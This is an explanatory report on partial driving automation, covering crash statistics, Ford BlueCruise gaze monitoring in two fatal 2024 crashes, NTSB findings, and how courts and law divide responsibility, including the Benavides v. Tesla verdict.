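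All of these studies compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not anyone was using it. Cicchino cites data in which 28% of General Motors cars with Super Cruise were never driven with it on. Volvo drivers in an earlier trial used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. When use is this low, a large harm or benefit is hard to detect. If BMW's system doubled the risk of leaving the lane while it was on, and drivers used it for 15% of their motorway miles, cars with the system would have only 15% more of these crashes, which is within the range of uncertainty in the table.

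IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison fairly reflects the evidence for a safety benefit. But partial automation, unlike heated seats, encourages drivers to pick up their phones. The lack of a measurable increase in crashes is not good evidence that this loss of attention is harmless. The Nissan and BMW systems are also early designs, so newer ones could be better or worse.

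Cicchino cites more favourable evidence from LeBlanc and colleagues, who studied Cadillac drivers and found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. Smoother driving might well prevent some crashes, but hard braking is an indirect measure and is of little use for judging the rare case in which the car does not brake at all.

The total benefit could not be very large, because only 6% of police-reported American crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstates, and other technology already prevents many such crashes.

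Driverless taxis are a separate matter because nobody in the car has to notice what the system misses. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore limit their favourable results for Waymo in *Rise of the machines* to driverless operation.

### Manufacturers' figures and federal crash reports

Tesla has published crash rates for miles driven with Autopilot and for miles driven with only its active safety features. These rates are hard to compare because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a Virginia Tech study of 47 vehicles, confirms that most Level 2 use is on motorways.

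The effect of this is easy to estimate. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of American miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A mile on any other road was therefore about three times as likely to involve a crash:

(90% ÷ 74%) ÷ (10% ÷ 26%) ≈ 3.2

A system that did nothing would appear to cut crashes by two thirds if people switched it on only on interstates. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. A fair comparison also has to account for when drivers switch assistance off. They tend to do so when conditions become difficult, so some of the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving.

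Federal crash reports cannot fill the gap because they leave out mileage and many minor crashes. Manufacturers also varied in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from. The NTSB found, for example, that Ford's cars do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that Ford was sometimes slow to learn of crashes involving its automation. A company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor because it knows about more of them. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive.

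The United States also has no federal requirement for cars to record what partial automation was doing before a crash. Without such a record, a police officer may have only the driver's word for whether the system was on. Investigators can establish much more when they examine a crash in depth, and they have often found that the driver was distracted. But they examine very few crashes, and they don't examine the far more numerous trips that equally distracted drivers complete safely. Researchers need data on both the crashes and the safe trips to work out how much distraction adds to the risk.

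## Camera monitoring and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

A camera aimed at the driver's face is meant to detect long looks away from the road, which a steering-wheel sensor misses. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with such cameras drove into stationary cars at motorway speed while BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, and three people died. In both crashes, Ford's software classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

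### From a face to a warning

The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's face. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates which way they are pointing, and works out which part of the car lies in that direction. According to the NTSB, Ford divides the view into zones that include the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen, the side windows and the footwells. The system counts the driver as attentive only when their gaze falls in the windscreen zone.

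If the driver looks away from the windscreen for five seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the panel, the car shows only the visual warning at first and sounds the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

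The timer resets as soon as the camera detects the driver looking at the windscreen, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds will never get a warning, despite looking elsewhere 96% of the time. At 70 mph, the car travels about 150 metres during each look away. The rule for resetting the timer therefore matters as much as the five-second limit. A lenient rule spares careful drivers many unnecessary warnings, but it also counts a brief glance as a return to driving.

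### San Antonio: three looks at the road

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid it. The NTSB could not establish why the CR-V had stopped, but its driver, who died in the crash, had about four times Texas's legal blood alcohol limit.

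The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication. He had been following directions on the central touchscreen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The camera's records for the last five seconds appear to differ from his account. The distances here are calculated from the car's speed.

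| Looking at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Touchscreen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Touchscreen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total. (Another passage of the NTSB's report puts the total at 0.4 seconds.) Each look at the road reset the timer, so the car gave no warning, and the software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. Each look at the touchscreen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance, so a rule that judges each glance separately would not have flagged any of them.

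A person can sometimes spot danger in less than half a second. The NTSB cites a 2019 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. Half of the clips contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to answer correctly 80% of the time, and older ones about 0.45 seconds. But in a 2022 study in which only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a nearly empty motorway at night is much more like the second study, because drivers there have little reason to expect a stopped car.

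Drivers also respond more slowly after looking away from the road for longer. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none of them crashed.

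The car had already warned the driver in San Antonio twice for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, by adding the four seconds in the table to two looks of either five or eight seconds each. The look that triggered the first warning must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds. It also omits any looks away that left no record.

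### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died. The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis.

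In this crash, the camera system recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The one photograph it saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her eyes open and facing forward, her arms resting on the steering wheel, and her left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the wheel.

Investigators thought the object was probably a phone, and tested whether the camera would have detected someone looking at one there. They put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E, copied the position in the photograph, and asked the driver to look at several points. When the driver looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the software correctly classified the gaze as directed at the instrument panel. When the driver looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, it classified the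 gaze as directed at the windscreen.

A gaze camera estimates the direction in which the driver is looking, and a phone held up in front of the road lies in the same direction as the road. The camera also faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. In principle, software could detect that the driver is looking at something close, because the eyes turn inwards to focus on it. But for a phone 60 centimetres away, each eye turns by only about 3 degrees, and the Mach-E's camera can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees.

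The test with one driver in a parked car shows that the camera could miss a phone in that position, but it is much weaker evidence of what the driver in the crash was doing. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, and nobody was able to examine the phone. Alcohol could also explain why someone facing the road failed to respond, so the NTSB describes the phone only as a likely cause of distraction.

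### More time than the deer allowed

No driver could have stopped for the deer, but under the same formula and assumptions, a supervising driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond could have stopped in these crashes.

| | Clear view | Time available | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, 100 km/h | 60 m | 2.2 s | 125 m |
| San Antonio, 75 mph | 396 m | 12 s | 163 m |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 160 m, perhaps less | 5 s, perhaps less | 151 m |
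| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 160 m, perhaps less | 8 s, perhaps less | 79 m |

In San Antonio, an attentive driver would have had more than twice the distance needed. It is hard to tell at 396 metres that a car is stationary, especially at night, because its image grows very slowly at first. But the road was lit, at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and traffic was light enough to change lanes. Another driver had just steered round the Honda at 65 to 70 mph. That driver's account suggests the Ford was too far behind for the other car to have hidden the Honda until the last moment.

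The Philadelphia crash is less clear. Another car ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash. It may have hidden them for part of the five seconds, and the Ford's data began too late to show when it changed lanes. At 71 mph, even a sober driver with an unobstructed view would have had only about nine metres to spare. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could have responded depends heavily on the 45 mph limit, at which the driver would have needed only half the distance.

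Neither crash shows what a hands-on-wheel requirement would have achieved, because both cars were in hands-free mode. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the Ford had twice switched to its hands-on mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, and both times it sensed a hand within two seconds. He might have complied just as quickly later and kept looking at the touchscreen. In Philadelphia, the driver's forearms were already resting on the wheel, and a torque sensor might have registered them as hands. But a requirement might have discouraged her from holding a phone.

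### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It found that the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, probably by a phone. It found that the driver's speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management properly with BlueCruise.

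The camera does not appear in either list of causes, whereas the NTSB had named Autopilot's poor monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash. But its separate findings criticise the camera system strongly. It recommended that Ford change the system in new vehicles in three ways:

- It should warn drivers about short looks away that add up over a longer period.
- It should distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in front of it.
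- It should time its warnings to keep looks away as short as possible.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car capable of Level 2 automation. It also repeated a recommendation that new vehicles detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had told the US transport department to issue a rule on impaired-driving technology by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

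Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor, ArcaMax reported. Fortune (2026) quotes Ford as promising to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Alcohol certainly helps explain the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, however, the intoxicated driver was in the stationary car, so alcohol may explain why there was an obstacle, but not why the Ford's driver failed to avoid it.

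The absence of defects is a limited defence. Ford designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds, and the cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. If both worked correctly, repairing a faulty part would not have prevented the crash, and the design itself needs to change.

Ford can also point to how much people have used BlueCruise. Drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, according to *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran). By the end of 2025, Ford had told NHTSA of three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems, including these two. Federal crash reports are too incomplete to confirm that the rate of fatal crashes is as low as these figures suggest.

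NHTSA is conducting its own investigation of BlueCruise, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis in January 2025, according to CBT News. On 3 December 2026, Ford announced a second generation of the system that will drive a pickup from motorway entrance to exit, still under the driver's supervision, according to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. The first trucks go on sale next year. Drivers will have even less to do, so they will depend more on the camera's rules.

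### Counting the looks away

Euro NCAP already tests for most of what the NTSB wants. The comparison below uses its October 2025 protocol, as the NTSB summarises it.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
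| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Even these limits, read literally, allow a driver to look away in short bursts for just under ten seconds, watch the road for two, and start again. That driver would be looking away about 80% of the time, compared with 96% under Ford's rule.

In San Antonio, the three-second limit would have brought the second warning forward by at least two seconds, to when the Honda was still more than 330 metres away. It is less clear that the running total would have helped. The driver's recorded looks away in the last 13 seconds add up to at least nine seconds, but the report gives no gaze direction for about three seconds in the middle, and a two-second look at the road during that gap would have reset the count.

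Manufacturers have to meet Euro NCAP's requirements only if they want its top ratings. EU law, by contrast, has required distraction warnings, including during manual driving, in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. However, the original text of the UN's Regulation 171 can accept the same 0.2-second glance as Ford's system.

In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards on partial automation under a test procedure it published in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object. They also try to get around the hands-on requirement, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, began its own ratings in 2023.

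Both organisations rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, according to the NTSB, although they disagreed about some cars. A good ranking may depend more on how the other systems perform than on whether a camera would catch a driver who looks at a screen 80% of the time. The US government does not rate driver monitoring. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy told the NTSB's board that an American car can earn five stars for safety without any collision-prevention technology.

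### Whether a warning brings attention back

A better camera helps only if drivers start paying attention when it warns them. In the Volvo experiments near Gothenburg, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the reminded drivers still hit the obstacle.

The warnings in the two Ford crashes had a short-lived effect at best. In San Antonio, the second warning came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver probably looked up, since the car did not escalate the warning, but three seconds later he was looking at the touchscreen. In Philadelphia, the car warned the driver 26 seconds before impact and recorded her eyes on the road three seconds after the warning. If she was using a phone, she may have learned from the warning to hold it where the car would record her eyes as on the road.

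Drivers learn what they can get away with under a monitoring system. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cited the study by IIHS and MIT in which Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the reminders while doing other things. Those reminders depended on steering torque, so the result may not fully apply to cameras, which are harder to satisfy without looking up. But a fixed timer that is easy to reset encourages the same habit. Homendy uses adaptive cruise control without lane centring because, she said, "I will get distracted."

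To test a gaze warning properly, researchers would need to measure how drivers respond to an obstacle, as well as whether their eyes return to the windscreen. They could give some drivers Ford's 0.2-second reset and others a 2-second one for several weeks, then stage a safe encounter with a stopped car and compare when the drivers begin to brake or steer. The weeks of practice matter because drivers who heed the warning on the first day may later learn to glance up and carry on with what they were doing.

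### The Comma investigation

Drivers can also add partial automation to a car they already own. The American company Comma sells a $999 device that mounts on the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. Its open-source software, openpilot, can steer the car and, in some models, control its speed. A camera in the device monitors the driver for distraction and fatigue.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering about 30,000 of these devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes also injured 11 people. The agency is concerned that cars with the device may not have detected or responded adequately to stationary or slow vehicles in their lane, or to vehicles merging into it.

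One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026, according to IT之家. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights flashing, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a modified version of Comma's openpilot made by people outside the company. Comma warns on its website that a stationary vehicle in the lane may affect the system's performance, and that the software limits how hard it brakes.

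These reports do not yet show that the device caused any of the crashes. The Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论 points out that a device can receive power without controlling the car, and that in some models the manufacturer's own cruise control still does the braking. It is also unclear whether the drivers were watching the road. But open-source software creates a problem that Ford does not have, because anyone able to change how openpilot drives may also be able to change how strictly it monitors the driver. A test of the original version may therefore not apply to the version in a particular car.

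### What gaze cannot reveal

A future camera may be able to spot a raised phone, and a longer reset would catch more drivers who keep looking at a screen. But drivers can also disengage while looking at the road. The NTSB notes that their minds can wander when little is happening around them, and the driver may not notice either.

Ford designed the Mach-E's camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work when BlueCruise is steering. A driver who is drunk or half asleep but facing forward can therefore pass the camera's check.

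Tracking a driver's gaze also cannot show what the driver expects the car to do. The Volvo drivers who watched the garbage bag and waited for the car to steer around it had an expectation mismatch. As long as they kept their eyes on the road, even a system using Euro NCAP's limits would not have warned them.

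## How law and public judgement assign responsibility

When a partially automated car crashes, a court may punish the driver, order the driver to pay compensation, or order the manufacturer to pay. Each outcome has its own conditions, and only some of them depend on whether the driver could have avoided the crash. At Level 2, the law generally treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver, even while the car is steering, braking and accelerating. At Level 3, German law moves some of the responsibility away from that person, and Britain and China are preparing to do the same.

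### The driver's position at Level 2

China's Supreme People's Court stated the rule for Level 2 systems in guiding case 271, one of the decisions it publishes to guide other courts. Someone who switches on driver assistance is still the person carrying out the driving task and must ensure that the car is driven safely. According to a former prosecutor interviewed by 法治日报, the same rule applies to fines and penalty points. If a Level 2 system runs a red light by itself, the police penalise the driver, who has no legal way to pass the points or the fine to the manufacturer.

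Many other countries start from an older rule in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which says that "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle" (quoted in Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*). Requiring drivers to be able to control the vehicle is different from requiring them to avoid a particular obstacle.

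### What changes at Level 3

| | Germany | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Road traffic bill, first reading August 2026 |
| What moves responsibility | Using an approved system within its intended conditions | Switching on an authorised self-driving feature | Not settled until the bill passes |
| What the person must still do | Stay alert enough to take over on request, or when it is obvious that they must | Stay fit to drive and respond to a request | Take over when asked, in the Level 3 trials |
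| Time allowed after a request | "Sufficient"; 10 seconds in the usual technical rules | Long enough to take over safely; the Act gives no number | None in current national road law |

In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver but may turn their attention away from the road. They must take over without undue delay if the car asks them to, or if it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after a request before it begins an emergency stop. At 100 km/h it travels 278 metres in that time, and it must still respond to obstacles such as a deer. A driver who was allowed to be reading an email when the deer appeared has not neglected a duty to watch for it.

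Under German law, a car's registered keeper is liable for injuries to others even without being at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. Parliament doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million for crashes caused by automated driving. If the system was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Britain's Act goes further on criminal law by protecting the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls a "user-in-charge", from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. The protection ends when the time allowed by a take-over request runs out, and it never covers matters such as insurance or children's seat belts. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer.

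The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government has been aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver cannot rely on this protection in an ordinary car, even one that steers itself well.

China's bill would define automated driving in national law for the first time, along with the legal status of automated cars, the conditions for using them and who is responsible for violations. Shenzhen has had local rules since 2022. If an automated car there has a driver, the driver answers for violations and pays compensation, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A legal specialist at the carmaker Geely told 法治日报 that late requests for the driver to take over have already led to crashes.

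All these rules depend on what kind of system the authorities have approved, so a Level 2 car may drive almost as well as a Level 3 car and still leave the driver with all the duties. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between the two levels and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

### Criminal fault, negligence and defects

| Type of liability | What someone must prove | Who answers | Does the driver's ability to avoid the crash matter? |
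|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An offence, usually involving serious fault | Usually the driver | Usually |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused harm | The driver, through an insurer | Yes, compared with a reasonable driver |
| Keeper's strict liability | That operating the car caused harm | The keeper, through an insurer | No |
| Product liability | A defect that caused harm | The manufacturer or seller | Mainly in deciding what caused the crash and how to divide the damages |

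One crash can involve several kinds of responsibility. Suppose a Level 2 car runs wide in a bend and injures someone in the oncoming lane. Prosecutors might find that the driver did nothing criminal, while a civil court finds that the driver was going a little too fast and that the car should have slowed down or warned them. The driver and the manufacturer would then each pay part of the compensation.

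The Chinese Supreme Court's 2026 opinion on disputes involving AI expressly allows this division. If a defect and a driver's fault combine to cause one injury, the victim can claim from both responsible parties, and each pays according to its contribution. A lawyer quoted by 法治日报 gives the example of a driver who lets go of the wheel and falls asleep in a car whose alarm fails. Exaggerated advertising can also make a seller liable, and a buyer who proves fraud can claim a refund plus three times the price.

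A new European Union product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. This could help someone injured by a steering failure that only the manufacturer's data can explain.

In guiding case 271, a criminal case, a man surnamed Wang drove away from home after drinking in the early hours of 13 September 2025. He switched on the car's Level 2 system, used an illegal accessory to defeat its monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. About 22 minutes after he set out, the car stopped in the road near his destination, and passers-by called the police. The court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

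Wang had not hit anything, but he was asleep in the passenger seat and could not have avoided an obstacle. He was guilty because he had made himself unable to drive. His case is therefore of little help in judging an attentive driver whose car gives them too little time to react.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

Responsibility is harder to assign in *Benavides v. Tesla* because both the driver and the car failed to respond. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

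On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, an unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot's top speed on this kind of road was 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

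McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee could have avoided the crash. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) if he had been looking. At 62 mph, a car takes 11 seconds to cover that distance. Under the assumptions used earlier for the deer, even a supervising driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond could have stopped in about 124 metres.

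The car might also have done more. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds and about 46 metres before impact, giving only a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

McGee was responsible for avoiding the Tahoe under the Level 2 design. He testified that he knew this at the time, but also that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He could hold both beliefs, just as the Volvo test drivers knew they had to supervise and still waited for the car to steer round the bag.

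Having a hand on the wheel did not prevent the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) stated that McGee was holding the wheel with one hand while he searched for the phone with the other. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. It had already locked him out once on the day of the crash.

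### How the jury divided the fault

The injured man and the dead woman's family claimed that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) summarises the design claim, they argued that the car should have:

- prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
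- monitored the driver with a camera
- braked for hazards outside its lane.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the other, they consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under both tests, the court must judge the product by what was technically possible when the company made it.

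Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features, and that tests of the most advanced models showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was looking at the floor with his foot on the accelerator. People drop phones and run stop signs in ordinary cars too, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

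These arguments are good against the claim about braking but weaker against the claim that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot could be used and by whom. The car's software had classified Card Sound Road as something other than a motorway, since it had limited the car's speed to 45 mph. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could switch it on elsewhere. Tesla also had records of McGee's misuse. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the stricter lockouts Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended his access before the day of the crash.

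NHTSA had reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot in general. It found that the system's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its strong steering and ease of use encouraged them to rely on it. The agency also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. But there was no evidence that McGee had heard Elon Musk's promises about the car, and he did not think they had influenced his decision to buy it.

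On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and awarded $243 million against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share of that was about $43 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. These applied only to Tesla, so it owes far more than a third of the total award. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

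The split shows that a driver's clear fault doesn't protect a manufacturer from liability. It is less useful for cases where the driver could not have avoided the obstacle, because McGee had 11 seconds to react.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Its latest entry is for outside briefs filed on 9 July.

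The appeals court could overturn the finding of liability, order a new trial, or change only the punitive damages. Changing the punitive damages alone would make a large difference to what Tesla pays.

| Punitive damages | Approximate total for Tesla |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury awarded | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit it says Florida law imposes | $170 million |
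| Equal to its share, the limit it says the US Constitution imposes | $85 million |
| None | $43 million |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve any punishment. Tesla relies mainly on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla calls the record in that case "materially identical".

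The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warn that a manufacturer that adds one safety feature could become liable for leaving out others, and may therefore add none. This argument would be stronger if Autopilot were purely a safety feature. Researchers have not yet shown that partial automation reduces crashes beyond what emergency braking achieves, and the plaintiffs complained partly that Tesla had put too few limits on a convenience. The business groups also point out that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, a concern supported by Ford's difficulty with signs and bridges.

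Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the underlying question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old one. More verdicts would help answer it, but cases often end before a jury decides. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about an Autopilot crash involving a fire truck just before the jury could rule, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

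Legislators could also change the rules. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that the bill's sponsor can file it again.

### Whom people blame

Jurors are members of the public, and experiments suggest the public tends to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who was in control, and a secondary driver, who could override the first. The researchers varied which driver was human and which was a machine.

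In some stories, the primary driver acted correctly until the secondary driver wrongly intervened, and participants blamed whoever had made the mistake, human or machine. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. When a human and a machine both made mistakes in this way, participants blamed the machine less.

A Level 2 crash usually resembles the second kind of story, in which the machine is the primary driver. Awad and colleagues also swapped the roles, which let them show that people were not simply blaming whoever had the last chance to intervene. They warn that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggest that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

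The Benavides jury also put most of the blame on the human, but it was not lenient towards Tesla. Jurors hear about warnings, design choices and a company's past conduct, while participants in an experiment read a short scenario. One verdict cannot show whether it or the experiments better predict the outcomes of future trials.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked participants to judge how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for crashes involving partial automation. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

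Beckers and colleagues think this may be unreasonable, and want the public to know more about how automation affects drivers. But participants did notice the driver's reduced ability, so ignorance cannot fully explain why they blamed the driver. Some may have blamed the driver for an earlier decision, such as relying on the system.

### Whether a duty requires the ability to fulfil it

Philosophers often express the driver's best defence as "ought implies can". The argument has three steps:

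1. People have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it.
2. When a deer steps out 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, no driver is able to stop.
3. So the driver has no duty to stop for that deer, and does nothing wrong by failing to.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin apply this idea to automated cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They accept that users could have a duty to watch the road and intervene, as long as intervening prevents crashes, but they doubt that people can stay attentive for long and recognise danger in time. They argue that it would be wrong to hold users responsible for not intervening if they never had a real chance to do so. They had more capable cars in mind than today's Level 2 systems, so their argument applies to those systems only when a hazard leaves the supervising driver equally unable to intervene.

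One objection is that drivers can be to blame for being unable to act. Wang could not have braked from the passenger seat, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, so a driver who looks at a phone for five seconds has broken that duty before the deer appears.

This answers the argument when drivers are distracted, but not when they are attentive. Someone who watches the road but needs an extra second because the car has been steering and braking has not made themselves unable to control it in the way Wang did. A duty to be able to control the car must also be one a person can fulfil.

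Negligence law also limits the argument, because negligence does not depend on what each individual was able to do. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), England's Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though she was doing her best. A Level 2 driver could therefore be negligent for failing to do something beyond their own ability. But if no competent driver could have stopped, the driver has met the standard.

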